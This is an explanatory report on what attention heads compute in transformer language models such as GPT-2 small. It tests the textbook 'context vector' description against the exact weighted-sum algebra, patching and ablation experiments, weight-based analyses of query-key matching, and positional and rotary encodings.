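# What attention heads compute in transformer language models, and how well the context-vector view describes it

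## How a transformer language model processes text

A transformer is the neural network design behind almost all large language models. Its most distinctive part is the attention head, a unit that moves information from one position in a text to another. Textbooks usually describe a head as weighting the earlier words by relevance and blending them into a "context vector", which enriches the current word. In this report, "context-vector view" means that textbook description. Some of the description is exact mathematics, and the rest is interpretation that experiments on real models can test.

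A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In a diagram in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

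### From text to vectors

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a teaching tool that runs the model GPT-2 in a web browser. Its example phrase, "Data visualization empowers", splits into four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". OpenAI released the GPT-2 family of models in 2019, and researchers still use its smallest member, GPT-2 small, for much of their work on attention heads.

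Each token in the model's vocabulary has an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) learned during training and stored as a row in a large table. In GPT-2 small, each embedding contains 768 numbers. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so it cannot reflect context. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". If "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" refers to the road instead of the chicken, but the embedding of "it" stays the same. Later parts of the network have to represent the difference in meaning.

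Embeddings also carry no information about word order. GPT-2 therefore has another table, with one vector for each position in the text, and adds the position's vector to the token's embedding. The token "powers" enters the network as its embedding plus the vector for position 4. Many other models instead build the distance between tokens into the attention computation at each layer.

This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every later component reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

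new stream = old stream + what the component computed

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything earlier layers have written to it. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Many people call the stream's vectors "embeddings" at every depth, but Elhage and colleagues avoid the word because the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens.

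### Inside a layer

GPT-2 small has twelve layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a small network called an MLP. Before the heads and the MLP each read the stream, layer normalisation shifts and rescales the vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned gain and offset.

A head computes how well two positions match using a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, the dot product of (2, 1) and (1, 0) is 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. The dot product is positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

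Before comparing positions, the head multiplies each position's stream vector by learned matrices to make three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query represents the current position in the comparison, the key represents a position it is compared with, and the value holds the information that position passes on. If the query at "powers" is (2, 1), and we invent keys of two numbers each, the computation runs as follows.

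| Position | Token | Key | Score (dot product) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | visualization | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | em | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | powers | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.03 |

The last column comes from the softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Here the four powers are 2.72, 7.39, 1 and 0.37, the total is 11.48, and "visualization" gets 7.39 / 11.48 = 0.64. A score one point higher always gives a weight about 2.7 times as large. Real heads first divide the scores by the square root of the key's length (√64 = 8 in GPT-2 small), because exponentials of large numbers cause trouble in training.

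The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. This sum is the context vector. The head multiplies it by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "powers".

"Powers" comes last in the phrase, so its heads can draw on all four positions. The causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The program enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. At "visualization", scores of 1 and 2 for the first two positions would give weights of 0.27 and 0.73, with zero weight for "em" and "powers". "Data" can draw only on itself, so in every head it gives itself a weight of 1. The mask is needed for training, when the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. Without it, position 2 could draw on position 3, which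 contains the answer, and the exercise would be worthless.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a "feedforward layer") processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. In GPT-2 small, it expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a function that moves most negative numbers close to zero, and compresses the result back to 768. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens. If the word "visualization" affects what the model predicts after "powers", at least one attention head carried that influence between positions.

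### From the last vector to the next token

After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the stream at the last position once more and computes the dot product of the result with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These dot products are the logits, the raw scores for the next token, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities. GPT-2 reuses the embedding table for this step, so each token's input and output vectors are the same.

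Researchers often measure effects in logits because differences between logits are easy to interpret. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability, regardless of the other tokens' logits. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

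The same decoding step works on the stream at earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. In an example from Northeastern University, the top candidate for the next word after "Miles Davis plays the" changes with depth from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" to "trumpet".

*Flag Varieties* (2026) lists GPT-2 small as having 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, a width of 768 and a head dimension of 64, which is the length of each query, key and value. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) adds a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens. The model has 144 heads and, according to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each head has four matrices of 768 by 64, so all the heads together hold about 28 million parameters. The MLPs hold about 57 million and the token table about 39 million.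 The largest current models have trillions of parameters, but Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 for teaching partly because its architecture resembles that of its more advanced successors.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single entries of the residual stream tend to mean little. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would change the entries but leave the model's behavior identical. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space that stand for something describable, such as "this text is in French" or "the current word is a surname". A 768-dimensional space has room for far more than 768 directions if they can overlap a little. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a separate, small network that learns to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a long list of candidate directions,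 often tens of thousands, with a penalty for using many at once. It approximates each vector as a sum of perhaps a few dozen directions, each with its own strength. People then name the directions by reading the texts on which each is strong, but these names are hypotheses that need testing.

### How researchers study a head

The easiest way to study a head is to run the model on a text and look at the head's attention pattern, the full table of weights from each position to each other position. The pattern gives the exact proportions in which the head mixed its value vectors, but it does not show what those vectors contained or whether any later layer used the result.

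A researcher can analyze a trained head's weights without running the model on any text. The head's matrices are fixed, so the researcher can multiply them together to work out which tokens the head would match with which, and what it would write for each. Elhage and colleagues did this for models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The method is harder to apply in deeper models because a head in layer 9, for example, receives vectors that eight earlier layers have already altered, and the head's own weights do not determine what those vectors will be.

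The remaining approach is to intervene by changing something inside the model and observing the effect on the output. In an ablation, the researcher removes a head's contribution. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this in GPT-2 small by replacing a head's output with an average, because setting it to zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. Their test sentences resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next token should be "Mary". They averaged each head's output over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names, so the average preserved information about the grammar but not about which names appeared. In the intact model, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on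 average, a gap that makes the correct name about 35 times as probable. They measured the effect of an ablation as the change in that gap.

Activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another, is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the internal values, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces one value, such as the output of a single head, with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that head's output carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so the experiment does not detect components that respond only to those shared features. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would identify components that track language.

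These experiments support causal claims because the researcher can run the same model on the same input twice, with only one internal value changed, so any difference in the output must come from that change. An attention pattern alone does not show whether the prediction depends on the head. A head may put 0.64 of its weight on "visualization" when another head supplies the same information, or when no later layer uses its output, and the pattern would look the same as if the prediction depended on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) therefore treats patterns as a source of hypotheses and interventions as the test.

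The result of an intervention can depend on the direction of copying. Copying a component's activation from a corrupted run into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for a behaviour, while copying from clean into corrupted tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a behaviour that needs two components at once. Copying from corrupted into clean finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Copying from clean into corrupted finds neither, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. If either component is enough alone, the results reverse.

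Testing heads one at a time can also miss a great deal. *The price of knowing how a network computes* describes an experiment that swapped head outputs at the last position of prompts in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names. It tested all 144 heads individually and all 10,296 pairs. No single head scored above 0.073, but the best pair reached 0.466, more than three times the most that two heads could score if their effects simply added up. Reaching the threshold of 0.9 took three heads. Ablating a head can also understate its importance, because backup heads may partly take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost effect, which would make a head look less than a third as important as it was.

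In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that changing the measure of success or the way of corrupting the prompt could also change which conclusion a patching experiment supported. A patching result applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so a head that makes no difference on prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre may still matter a good deal in other text.

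## The context vector: what is exact and what is interpretation

The term "context vector" is older than the transformer. By 2014, researchers were building translation programs from two recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time and update an internal vector, the hidden state, at each step. An encoder network read the source sentence and compressed it into a single fixed-length vector, called the context vector. A decoder network then wrote the translation from that vector and the words it had already written.

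A sentence of fifty words had to fit into the same space as a sentence of five, and long sentences translated badly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, gave the decoder a new context vector for each word of the translation. Their encoder kept one vector h_j, an "annotation", for each source word j. To write word i, the decoder took a weighted sum over all the source words:

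c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

A small network scored how well each annotation fitted the decoder's current state, and a softmax turned the scores into the weights α_ij. On English-to-French translation, with both models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the new design raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. The new design trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the old design trained on sentences of up to 50.

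Bahdanau and colleagues also interpreted the formula, writing that a weight reflects the importance of its annotation in generating the next word. They supported this with pictures of the weights for four sentences. In one, the program translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the weight for "zone" fell mainly on "Area", although French reverses the word order. Such pictures show that the weights agree with a bilingual reader's expectations, which is weaker evidence than showing that the translation depends on the weights.

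The 2014 paper described what the sum contains more carefully than many later accounts. Each annotation joined the states of two networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, so it held information about the whole sentence with a focus on the words around position j. The decoder was therefore mixing summaries of the sentence, each focused on a different position, and a large weight on "Area" could also give it information about other words.

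*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept the weighted sum but dropped the recurrent networks. Language models inherited its self-attention, in which each position receives a sum over positions in the same text. Key vectors, used for matching, and value vectors, used as content, replace the annotations, which had served both purposes. The paper calls the result "a weighted sum of the values" and gives each layer eight heads, with value vectors of 64 numbers each.

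Several heads are useful because, under the formula, a single head applies one set of weights to everything it carries, so it cannot take one kind of information mostly from position 3 and another mostly from position 9. Vaswani and colleagues tested different numbers of heads on English-to-German translation, making each head smaller as the number rose to keep total computation the same. One head scored 24.9 BLEU, eight and sixteen both scored 25.8, and thirty-two scored 25.4.

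The older name, "context vector", is still used in teaching. A prominent example is Sebastian Raschka's textbook *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* (Manning), whose GitHub repository has more than 99,000 stars. Its third chapter, *Coding attention mechanisms*, says that attention turns inputs into "enhanced context vector representations" and describes a context vector as an enriched embedding. Raschka's article *Understanding and Coding the Self-Attention Mechanism of Large Language Models From Scratch* likewise describes self-attention as enhancing the information content of an embedding.

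The chapter's first worked example makes this reading natural because it has no learned matrices and averages the embeddings themselves. In "Your journey starts with one step", the embedding of "journey" is (0.55, 0.87, 0.66) and its context vector is (0.44, 0.65, 0.57). Both vectors are in the same three-dimensional space, so the second looks like a modified version of the first, even though "journey" has a weight of only 0.24 in the average and the other five words have a combined weight of 0.76. Once the chapter adds learned matrices, the context vector for "journey" becomes (0.31, 0.82), which is in a different, two-dimensional space. In a full model, the head's output is added to the residual stream, which preserves the original token.

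### The weighted-sum identity

Let x_j be the residual stream at position j after layer normalisation. A head with value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O computes

v_j = x_j W_V

z_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

o_i = z_i W_O

where the sum runs over the positions that i can draw on, from 1 to i. The vector z_i is the head's context vector, and o_i is the head output, which the model adds to the stream at position i. In GPT-2 small, v_j and z_i have 64 numbers, while x_j and o_i have 768. Because the weights are positive and sum to 1, z_i is a weighted average, and each of its entries lies between the smallest and largest corresponding entries of the value vectors.

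Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so

o_i = Σ_j α_ij (v_j W_O)

The projected value vector v_j W_O is what position j would add if it received all the attention. The head output therefore splits exactly into one piece per visible position, for any text and any trained weights.

The same rule of algebra gives the output of a whole layer. In practice, programs join the twelve context vectors at a position end to end, which gives 768 numbers, and multiply the result by one matrix of 768 by 768. The first 64 rows of that matrix multiply only the first head's numbers, the next 64 rows only the second head's, and so on. Each block of 64 rows is one head's W_O, and

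[z¹, z², …, z¹²] W = z¹W_O¹ + z²W_O² + … + z¹²W_O¹² = o¹ + o² + … + o¹²

Suppose two heads have the single numbers 2 and 3 as their context vectors, and the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Joining the context vectors and then multiplying by the matrix gives (2×1 + 3×1, 2×0 + 3×1) = (5, 3). Multiplying each context vector by its own row and adding the results gives (2, 0) + (3, 3) = (5, 3). *Transformer Circuits*, a review of the framework by Elhage and colleagues, notes this equivalence and says that it makes a single head easier to reason about.

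The blogger Giles Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 12*, points out that the output step in Raschka's code also adds a bias, a learned vector that is the same for every text. This bias is outside the sum over heads and belongs to the layer as a whole, not to any particular position. A bias in the value vectors behaves in much the same way. Because the attention weights sum to 1, adding a constant vector b to every value vector adds exactly b to the context vector, wherever the head attends.

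### A worked example

Suppose a head attends to three positions with scores of 2, 0 and 0 and value vectors of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The softmax turns the scores into weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

| Position | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.79 | (1, 0) | (0.79, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.11 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.11) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.11 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.11) |
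| Sum | | 1 | | (0.79, 0) |

Positions 2 and 3 together receive 21% of the attention, but their contributions cancel, which the attention weights alone don't show. The context vector is the same as if both value vectors were zero.

Value vectors also differ in length. If position 2's value vector were (0, 10) instead, its contribution would be (0, 1.07), which is longer than position 1's even though its weight is about seven times smaller. The output matrix can then change the relative lengths of the contributions, because it may stretch some directions and shrink others.

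A position's term in the sum also differs from the effect of deleting that position. If we delete position 3 from the original example, the softmax redistributes its weight to the other two positions. Their weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the context vector changes from (0.79, 0) to (0.88, 0.12). The first entry changes even though position 3 contributed nothing to it. The identity divides up the output for one fixed set of weights, and changing the text changes the weights.

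### Which current designs keep the identity

Most attention designs in current models still compute a softmax-weighted sum of value vectors. Raschka lists the main variants on the book's companion page. In multi-query and grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. Multi-head latent attention stores keys and values in a compressed form and expands them with additional matrices. Sparse and sliding-window attention limit which positions enter the sum. Rotary position encoding, a common way to build distance into the scores, changes the weights but not the value vectors. Gated attention multiplies the context vector by factors computed at the receiving position, and the result is still a sum with one term per position.

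Hybrid models are a partial exception because they use softmax attention in only some layers. The other layers use mechanisms such as linear attention, which omits the softmax. Without the softmax, the coefficients in the sum can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the result may not be an average. Some of these mechanisms also reduce the weight of older values or overwrite them.

### Three vectors with the same name

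Teaching materials use "context vector" for at least three things inside a transformer. In the final code in Manning's chapter, the variable `context_vec` holds, in turn, the separate heads' vectors, the joined list, and the layer's output after the matrix multiplication. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 15*, extends the name to the vectors that the model turns into logits after its last layer.

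| Vector | Size in GPT-2 small | Number per position | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head's context vector, z_i | 64 | 144 | Weighted average of that head's value vectors |
| One layer's attention output | 768 | 12 | Sum of the layer's twelve head outputs, plus a bias |
| Final vector, which yields the logits | 768 | 1 | Embeddings plus all attention and MLP outputs, normalised |

Other uses of the term add to the confusion. Jurafsky and Martin introduce attention as "a weighted sum of context vectors", where the context vectors are the inputs to the sum. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues apply the term to the internal state of one type of recurrent network, to the old encoder's single vector and to the result of attention. In a footnote, they warn readers not to confuse the first two and remark that the field has reused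 its terminology within a short time.

A description can fit one of these vectors and fail for another. Thomas writes that the final vector comes to represent the token most likely to follow, which is a reasonable description because the logits come directly from that vector. This doesn't mean that any one head's context vector represents the next token, since the final vector also includes the MLPs' outputs.

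Thomas supports his explanation with a short experiment on BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions. He took the embeddings of "to be or not to be" plus two special markers, and scored each one against the whole embedding table. For seven of the eight tokens, the token's own embedding scored highest, and for the eighth, its own embedding ranked second. This shows that an embedding table can be used to map vectors back to tokens. The experiment didn't use any attention layers, so it doesn't show what heads write.

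### Thomas's account of simple heads

Thomas's view of the context vector changed as he read Raschka's book and wrote notes on it. In January 2025, he thought that the context vector for "cat" in "the fat cat sat on the mat" would carry overtones of a cat that is sitting, perhaps a specific cat, with hints of a mat (Thomas, 2025, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 6*). In May, he concluded that this could be true of the attention mechanism as a whole but not of one head, and he called individual heads "dumb" (Thomas, 2025, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 13*).

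On this account, a head does one simple kind of matching, in which it finds tokens of one type for tokens of another. Rich representations come from running many heads in parallel and stacking many layers, so that heads in later layers work on what earlier ones produce. Thomas compares this to image recognition, where early layers may detect edges, later ones shapes, and even later ones dogs' faces. A description such as "a specific cat, sitting on a mat" might appear only after the third or fourth layer.

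Thomas illustrates how queries match keys with an imaginary head that links nouns to their articles. For "mat" at position 7, the query stands for "an article at position 6 or earlier, probably close by". For the second "the", the key stands for "an article at position 6". The two vectors point in similar directions, so their dot product is high. The query and key need to represent only a little information, such as whether a token is an article and where it is. The value vector can carry other information, and Thomas says its space can be "as rich as we like".

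The value vectors can be any length, but in GPT-2 small they are no longer than the keys and only a twelfth as long as the stream's vectors. Each head can therefore pass on only a small part of what a position holds.

Thomas gives the imaginary head a table of scores. In the row for "cat", the first "the" scores 0.8 and everything else scores 0. In the row for "mat", the second "the" scores 0.8, the first scores 0.1 and the rest score 0. All other rows contain only zeros. He interprets the table as describing a head that attends to articles when it processes nouns and otherwise does nothing.

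The softmax gives a different result because it depends only on the differences between scores, and a difference of 0.8 is small. The table below shows the weights for "mat" with Thomas's scores unchanged, divided by 8 (as is usual for keys of 64 numbers), and multiplied by 5 without the division.

| Token | Thomas's score | Weight | Weight after dividing scores by 8 | Weight with scores 5 times as large |
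|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| fat | 0 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| cat | 0 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| sat | 0 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| on | 0 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| mat | 0 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

With the original scores, the correct article gets 0.27 of the weight. After the usual division, it gets 0.16, barely more than the 0.14 that an equal split would give. The head would write roughly the average of all seven value vectors.

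Larger scores fix this row. To give the correct article a weight of 0.89, the score after division must be about 4, so the dot product must be about 32. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that if the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of their dot product would equal the number of entries in the key. With 64 entries, the standard deviation would be 8. A dot product of 32 is four standard deviations above the mean, so a selective head needs queries and keys that match far better than they would by chance.

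Thomas says in a footnote that he cannot think of a way for one head to pick out the closest "the". Larger scores also make this possible, if they rise steeply enough with closeness. In the last column, the nearer article receives about thirty times the weight of the farther one.

The rows of zeros are a harder problem, because multiplying zero by any number leaves zero. Equal scores produce equal weights, so at "sat" the head would give 0.25 to each of "The", "fat", "cat" and "sat", and at "on" it would give 0.2 to each of five tokens. Softmax weights always sum to 1, even when no token matches. To write almost nothing at these positions, the head needs to put its weight on a token that adds little to its output, and many trained heads use the first token of the text for this.

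Thomas also notices that tokens in his imaginary head don't attend especially to themselves. He supposes that they must do so in some other head, since a model could hardly compute a token's meaning in context without using the token itself. But no head has to do this, because the residual stream would carry "cat" to the next layer even if "cat" never attended to its own position.

None of this refutes Thomas's main idea. His numbers are illustrative, and he warns that trained heads have probably learned something "weird and abstract" that does not match human grammar. His account separates what one head does from what a stack of layers achieves, which the textbook description tends to merge. Determining whether trained heads are simple matchers requires evidence from their weights and behaviour, which an invented example cannot provide.

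### The claims that need evidence

The textbook description adds four claims to the weighted-sum identity. None of them follows from the algebra.

1. Attention weights show which tokens matter. A figure in Manning's chapter has the weights determine the "importance or contribution" of each input, and Jurafsky and Martin describe them as indicating proportional relevance. In the formula, a weight is only a multiplier. Its effect depends on the value vector it multiplies, on whether other contributions cancel the result, and on whether later layers use it. The claim predicts that interfering with a heavily weighted position will usually change the output more than interfering with a lightly weighted one.

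2. The head mixes the words at the positions it attends to. In GPT-2 small, this is nearly literal for the twelve heads in the first layer, whose value vectors depend only on a token and its position. The other 132 heads read streams that earlier layers have altered. Thomas describes information as "seeping rightwards" through the text from layer to layer. A head that attends to "cat" may therefore be collecting facts about earlier words instead of anything about cats.

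3. The result enriches the token that receives it. The exact statement is that the model adds o_i to the stream at position i. An added vector can supply information, but it can also cancel something already there. The stream at each position must also end up predicting the next token. In the sentence about Mary and John that Wang and colleagues used, the last word is "to" and the correct continuation is "Mary". A head that adds the direction for "Mary" at that position improves the prediction without making the representation of "to" any richer.

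4. Each head does one simple job. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that one head might learn to look for grammatical structure, another for pronouns and another for entities. Jurafsky and Martin say more cautiously that heads "might be specialized". Vaswani and colleagues wrote that heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", and illustrated this with attention patterns from one layer of a translation model, including two heads that seemed to link "its" to the words it referred to. A pattern on one sentence cannot show what the same head does on other texts. The same query and key matrices could match articles with nouns in one passage and something unrelated in another, so testing this claim requires following individual heads across a wide range of text.

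## How a head decides which tokens to weight

The weighted-sum identity takes the attention weights as given. They come from scores, and each score depends on the residual stream at two positions. The query at position i is x_i W_Q and the key at position j is x_j W_K, where x is the stream after layer normalisation, so the score is

s_ij = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ / √d = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d

d is the number of entries in the key vector, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns so that the multiplication yields a single number. W_Q and W_K appear only as the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, or W_QK for short. This product is the core of what Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, the part of a head that determines where it attends.

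The formula is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the stream at each position separately. If the stream at position i is the sum of two parts, the score is the sum of the two parts' separate scores, and the same holds for position j. Nearly every method for explaining attention scores relies on this property.

In GPT-2, a head's attention scores depend on its queries and keys only through their dot products, so rotating all the queries and keys in the same way would leave every score unchanged. Single entries of a query or key therefore have as little meaning on their own as single entries of the residual stream.

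In GPT-2 small, W_QK is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank, the number of independent input directions that can affect its output, is at most 64. This is because the head projects the stream vector at one position to a query of 64 numbers and the stream vector at the other to a key of 64 numbers, then computes the score from those. Any difference between two stream vectors that the projection removes cannot affect the score. At each position, at least 704 of the 768 dimensions therefore have no influence on where the head attends.

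### Matching unlike tokens

The dot product measures how well a query and a key align. Many explanations of attention describe this as similarity between tokens, but different matrices produce the query and the key, so the tokens behind them need not be alike. Suppose each stream is a vector of two numbers, (1, 0) for a noun and (0, 1) for an article, and W_QK has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). A noun as the query and an article as the key then give a score of 1 before the division by √d. Two nouns give 0, although their vectors are identical. Swapping the noun and the article also gives 0, because the matrix is not symmetric.

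How symmetric a trained model's W_QK matrices are depends on its training task. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) split W_QK into a symmetric part, which gives the same score when two tokens swap query and key roles, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign. They compared the sizes of these parts in many models, including members of the BERT, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Models that attend in both directions, such as BERT, had consistently more symmetric matrices than models that predict the next token. They suggest this is because filling in missing words uses each token in a pair to predict the other, whereas next-token training only uses earlier tokens to predict later ones.

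Some heads in GPT-2's first layer match similar tokens, while others don't. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used the weights alone to calculate how strongly each token in the vocabulary matches every other. Head 1 (counting from 0) gives its highest scores to identical tokens, so "similarity" describes it well. In head 7, the best matches for "iens" among all 50,257 tokens are "sap" and then "Al", as in "sapiens" and "Aliens". The top matches for "Jackson" include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". This head seems to help reassemble words and names that span several tokens.

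Kamoda and colleagues went beyond hand-picked examples by comparing each head's scores with counts of two-token sequences in a large collection of web text. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 1 averaged 0.40.

Without such a check, it is easy to read too much into a list of top matches. McCormick's *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections* describes a similar search in BERT. One first-layer head's matches for "dog" include "hot", "guard", "watch" and "guide", which suggest that the head matches a word with the other half of a phrase. But its matches for "cat" include "del", "bihar" and "hotel", which do not fit that pattern. Heads can also match words in more abstract ways, and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes heads that match words across languages or with their antonyms.

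### Position and content in GPT-2

The input to GPT-2's first layer is a token embedding e plus a position vector p. Multiplying out the bilinear form gives four terms, and a learned query bias adds two more. Kamoda and colleagues show that this split is exact, with layer normalisation included. In the table, W is W_QK with the normalisation's fixed steps folded in, and b is the query bias multiplied by the key matrix.

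| Term | Formula | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Token and token | e_i W e_jᵀ | Which two tokens they are |
| Position and position | p_i W p_jᵀ | Where the two tokens are |
| Position and token | p_i W e_jᵀ | Where the current token is, and which token it meets |
| Token and position | e_i W p_jᵀ | Which token is current, and where the other one is |
| Token alone | b e_jᵀ | Which token the other one is, whatever the current token |
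| Position alone | b p_jᵀ | Where the other token is, whatever the current token |

Layer normalisation divides the first four terms by σ_i σ_j and the last two by σ_j, where σ measures the spread of the entries of e + p at a position. The separation is not exact, because σ_j depends on both the token and its position. A bias in the key has no effect on the attention weights, because it adds the same amount to every score for a given query and the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

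Kamoda and colleagues removed each term in turn and found that the two mixed terms affected the attention weights less than the others did. In heads 1 and 7, the position-alone term rises almost steadily through the text. The causal mask hides everything after the current token, so the highest available value is usually nearby. The position-and-position term rises and falls in waves but also tends to be higher for close tokens. Together, the two terms concentrate the weight on the last few tokens. In real web text, head 7's average weights at position 500 looked much like this prediction, but head 1's did not, because its scores for identical tokens are large enough to override position.

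The token-alone term acts as a general preference for certain tokens. In head 7, its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68, so rare tokens tend to get more attention whatever the current token is.

For a fixed current token, three of the six terms contain p_j and three contain e_j. The softmax takes the exponential of their sum, which is the same as multiplying two separate factors:

α_ij = P_ij F_ij / Σ_k P_ik F_ik

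P is the positional factor and F is the content factor. P alone gives the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same. A LessWrong post, *positional kernels of attention heads*, calls this pattern the head's positional kernel. The example below uses three positions, with a strong content match at the farthest one.

| Position | Positional score | Content score | Weight from position alone | Final weight |
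|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (farthest) | 0 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 3 (nearest) | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

This arrangement lets a single head pick out the nearest "the". Thomas doubted this was possible because a head scores all tokens in parallel, so it has no information about a closer "the" when it scores the first one. The head can score each token without that information because the softmax compares the scores afterward. Suppose an article gets 3 points for content wherever it stands, and position adds 2 points to the nearer article and none to the farther one. The softmax turns their scores of 5 and 3 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

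Words other than articles also receive some weight. In "the fat cat sat on the mat", if position adds 0.4 points per token and those words get no points for content, the nearer article receives 0.77 of the weight at "mat" and the farther one 0.10. The other words share the rest.

The preference for the nearest token is partial. At 0.4 points per token, two articles that are two tokens apart would split their combined weight 0.69 to 0.31. A steeper slope would separate them better, but it would also let irrelevant words nearby outscore an article farther back. At 2 points per token, a gap of two tokens would subtract 4 points, more than a content score of 3 could offset.

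Heads 1, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 small's first layer all attend to earlier copies of the current token. According to *positional kernels of attention heads*, heads 1 and 10 give more weight to nearby copies, while head 5 weights copies almost equally across the text.

### Rotary encodings

Llama 3, Gemma and many other models add no position vector to the stream. They use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Both arrows turn by the same amount per position, so the angle between them changes only with the distance between the two tokens. If the arrows have lengths a and b and start at an angle φ to each other, the pair contributes

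a × b × cos(φ − gΔ)

to the score before scaling, where Δ is the distance in tokens and g is the speed of rotation. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

Fast pairs can select an exact distance. With g = 1 and φ = 1, the cosine is 1 at a distance of one token, 0.54 at distances of zero and two, and −0.42 at three. It rises back to 0.96 at seven, when the arrows have come almost full circle. A head therefore needs several pairs with different speeds to pick the previous token reliably. A slow pair's cosine barely changes over hundreds of tokens, so the pair can compare content almost regardless of distance.

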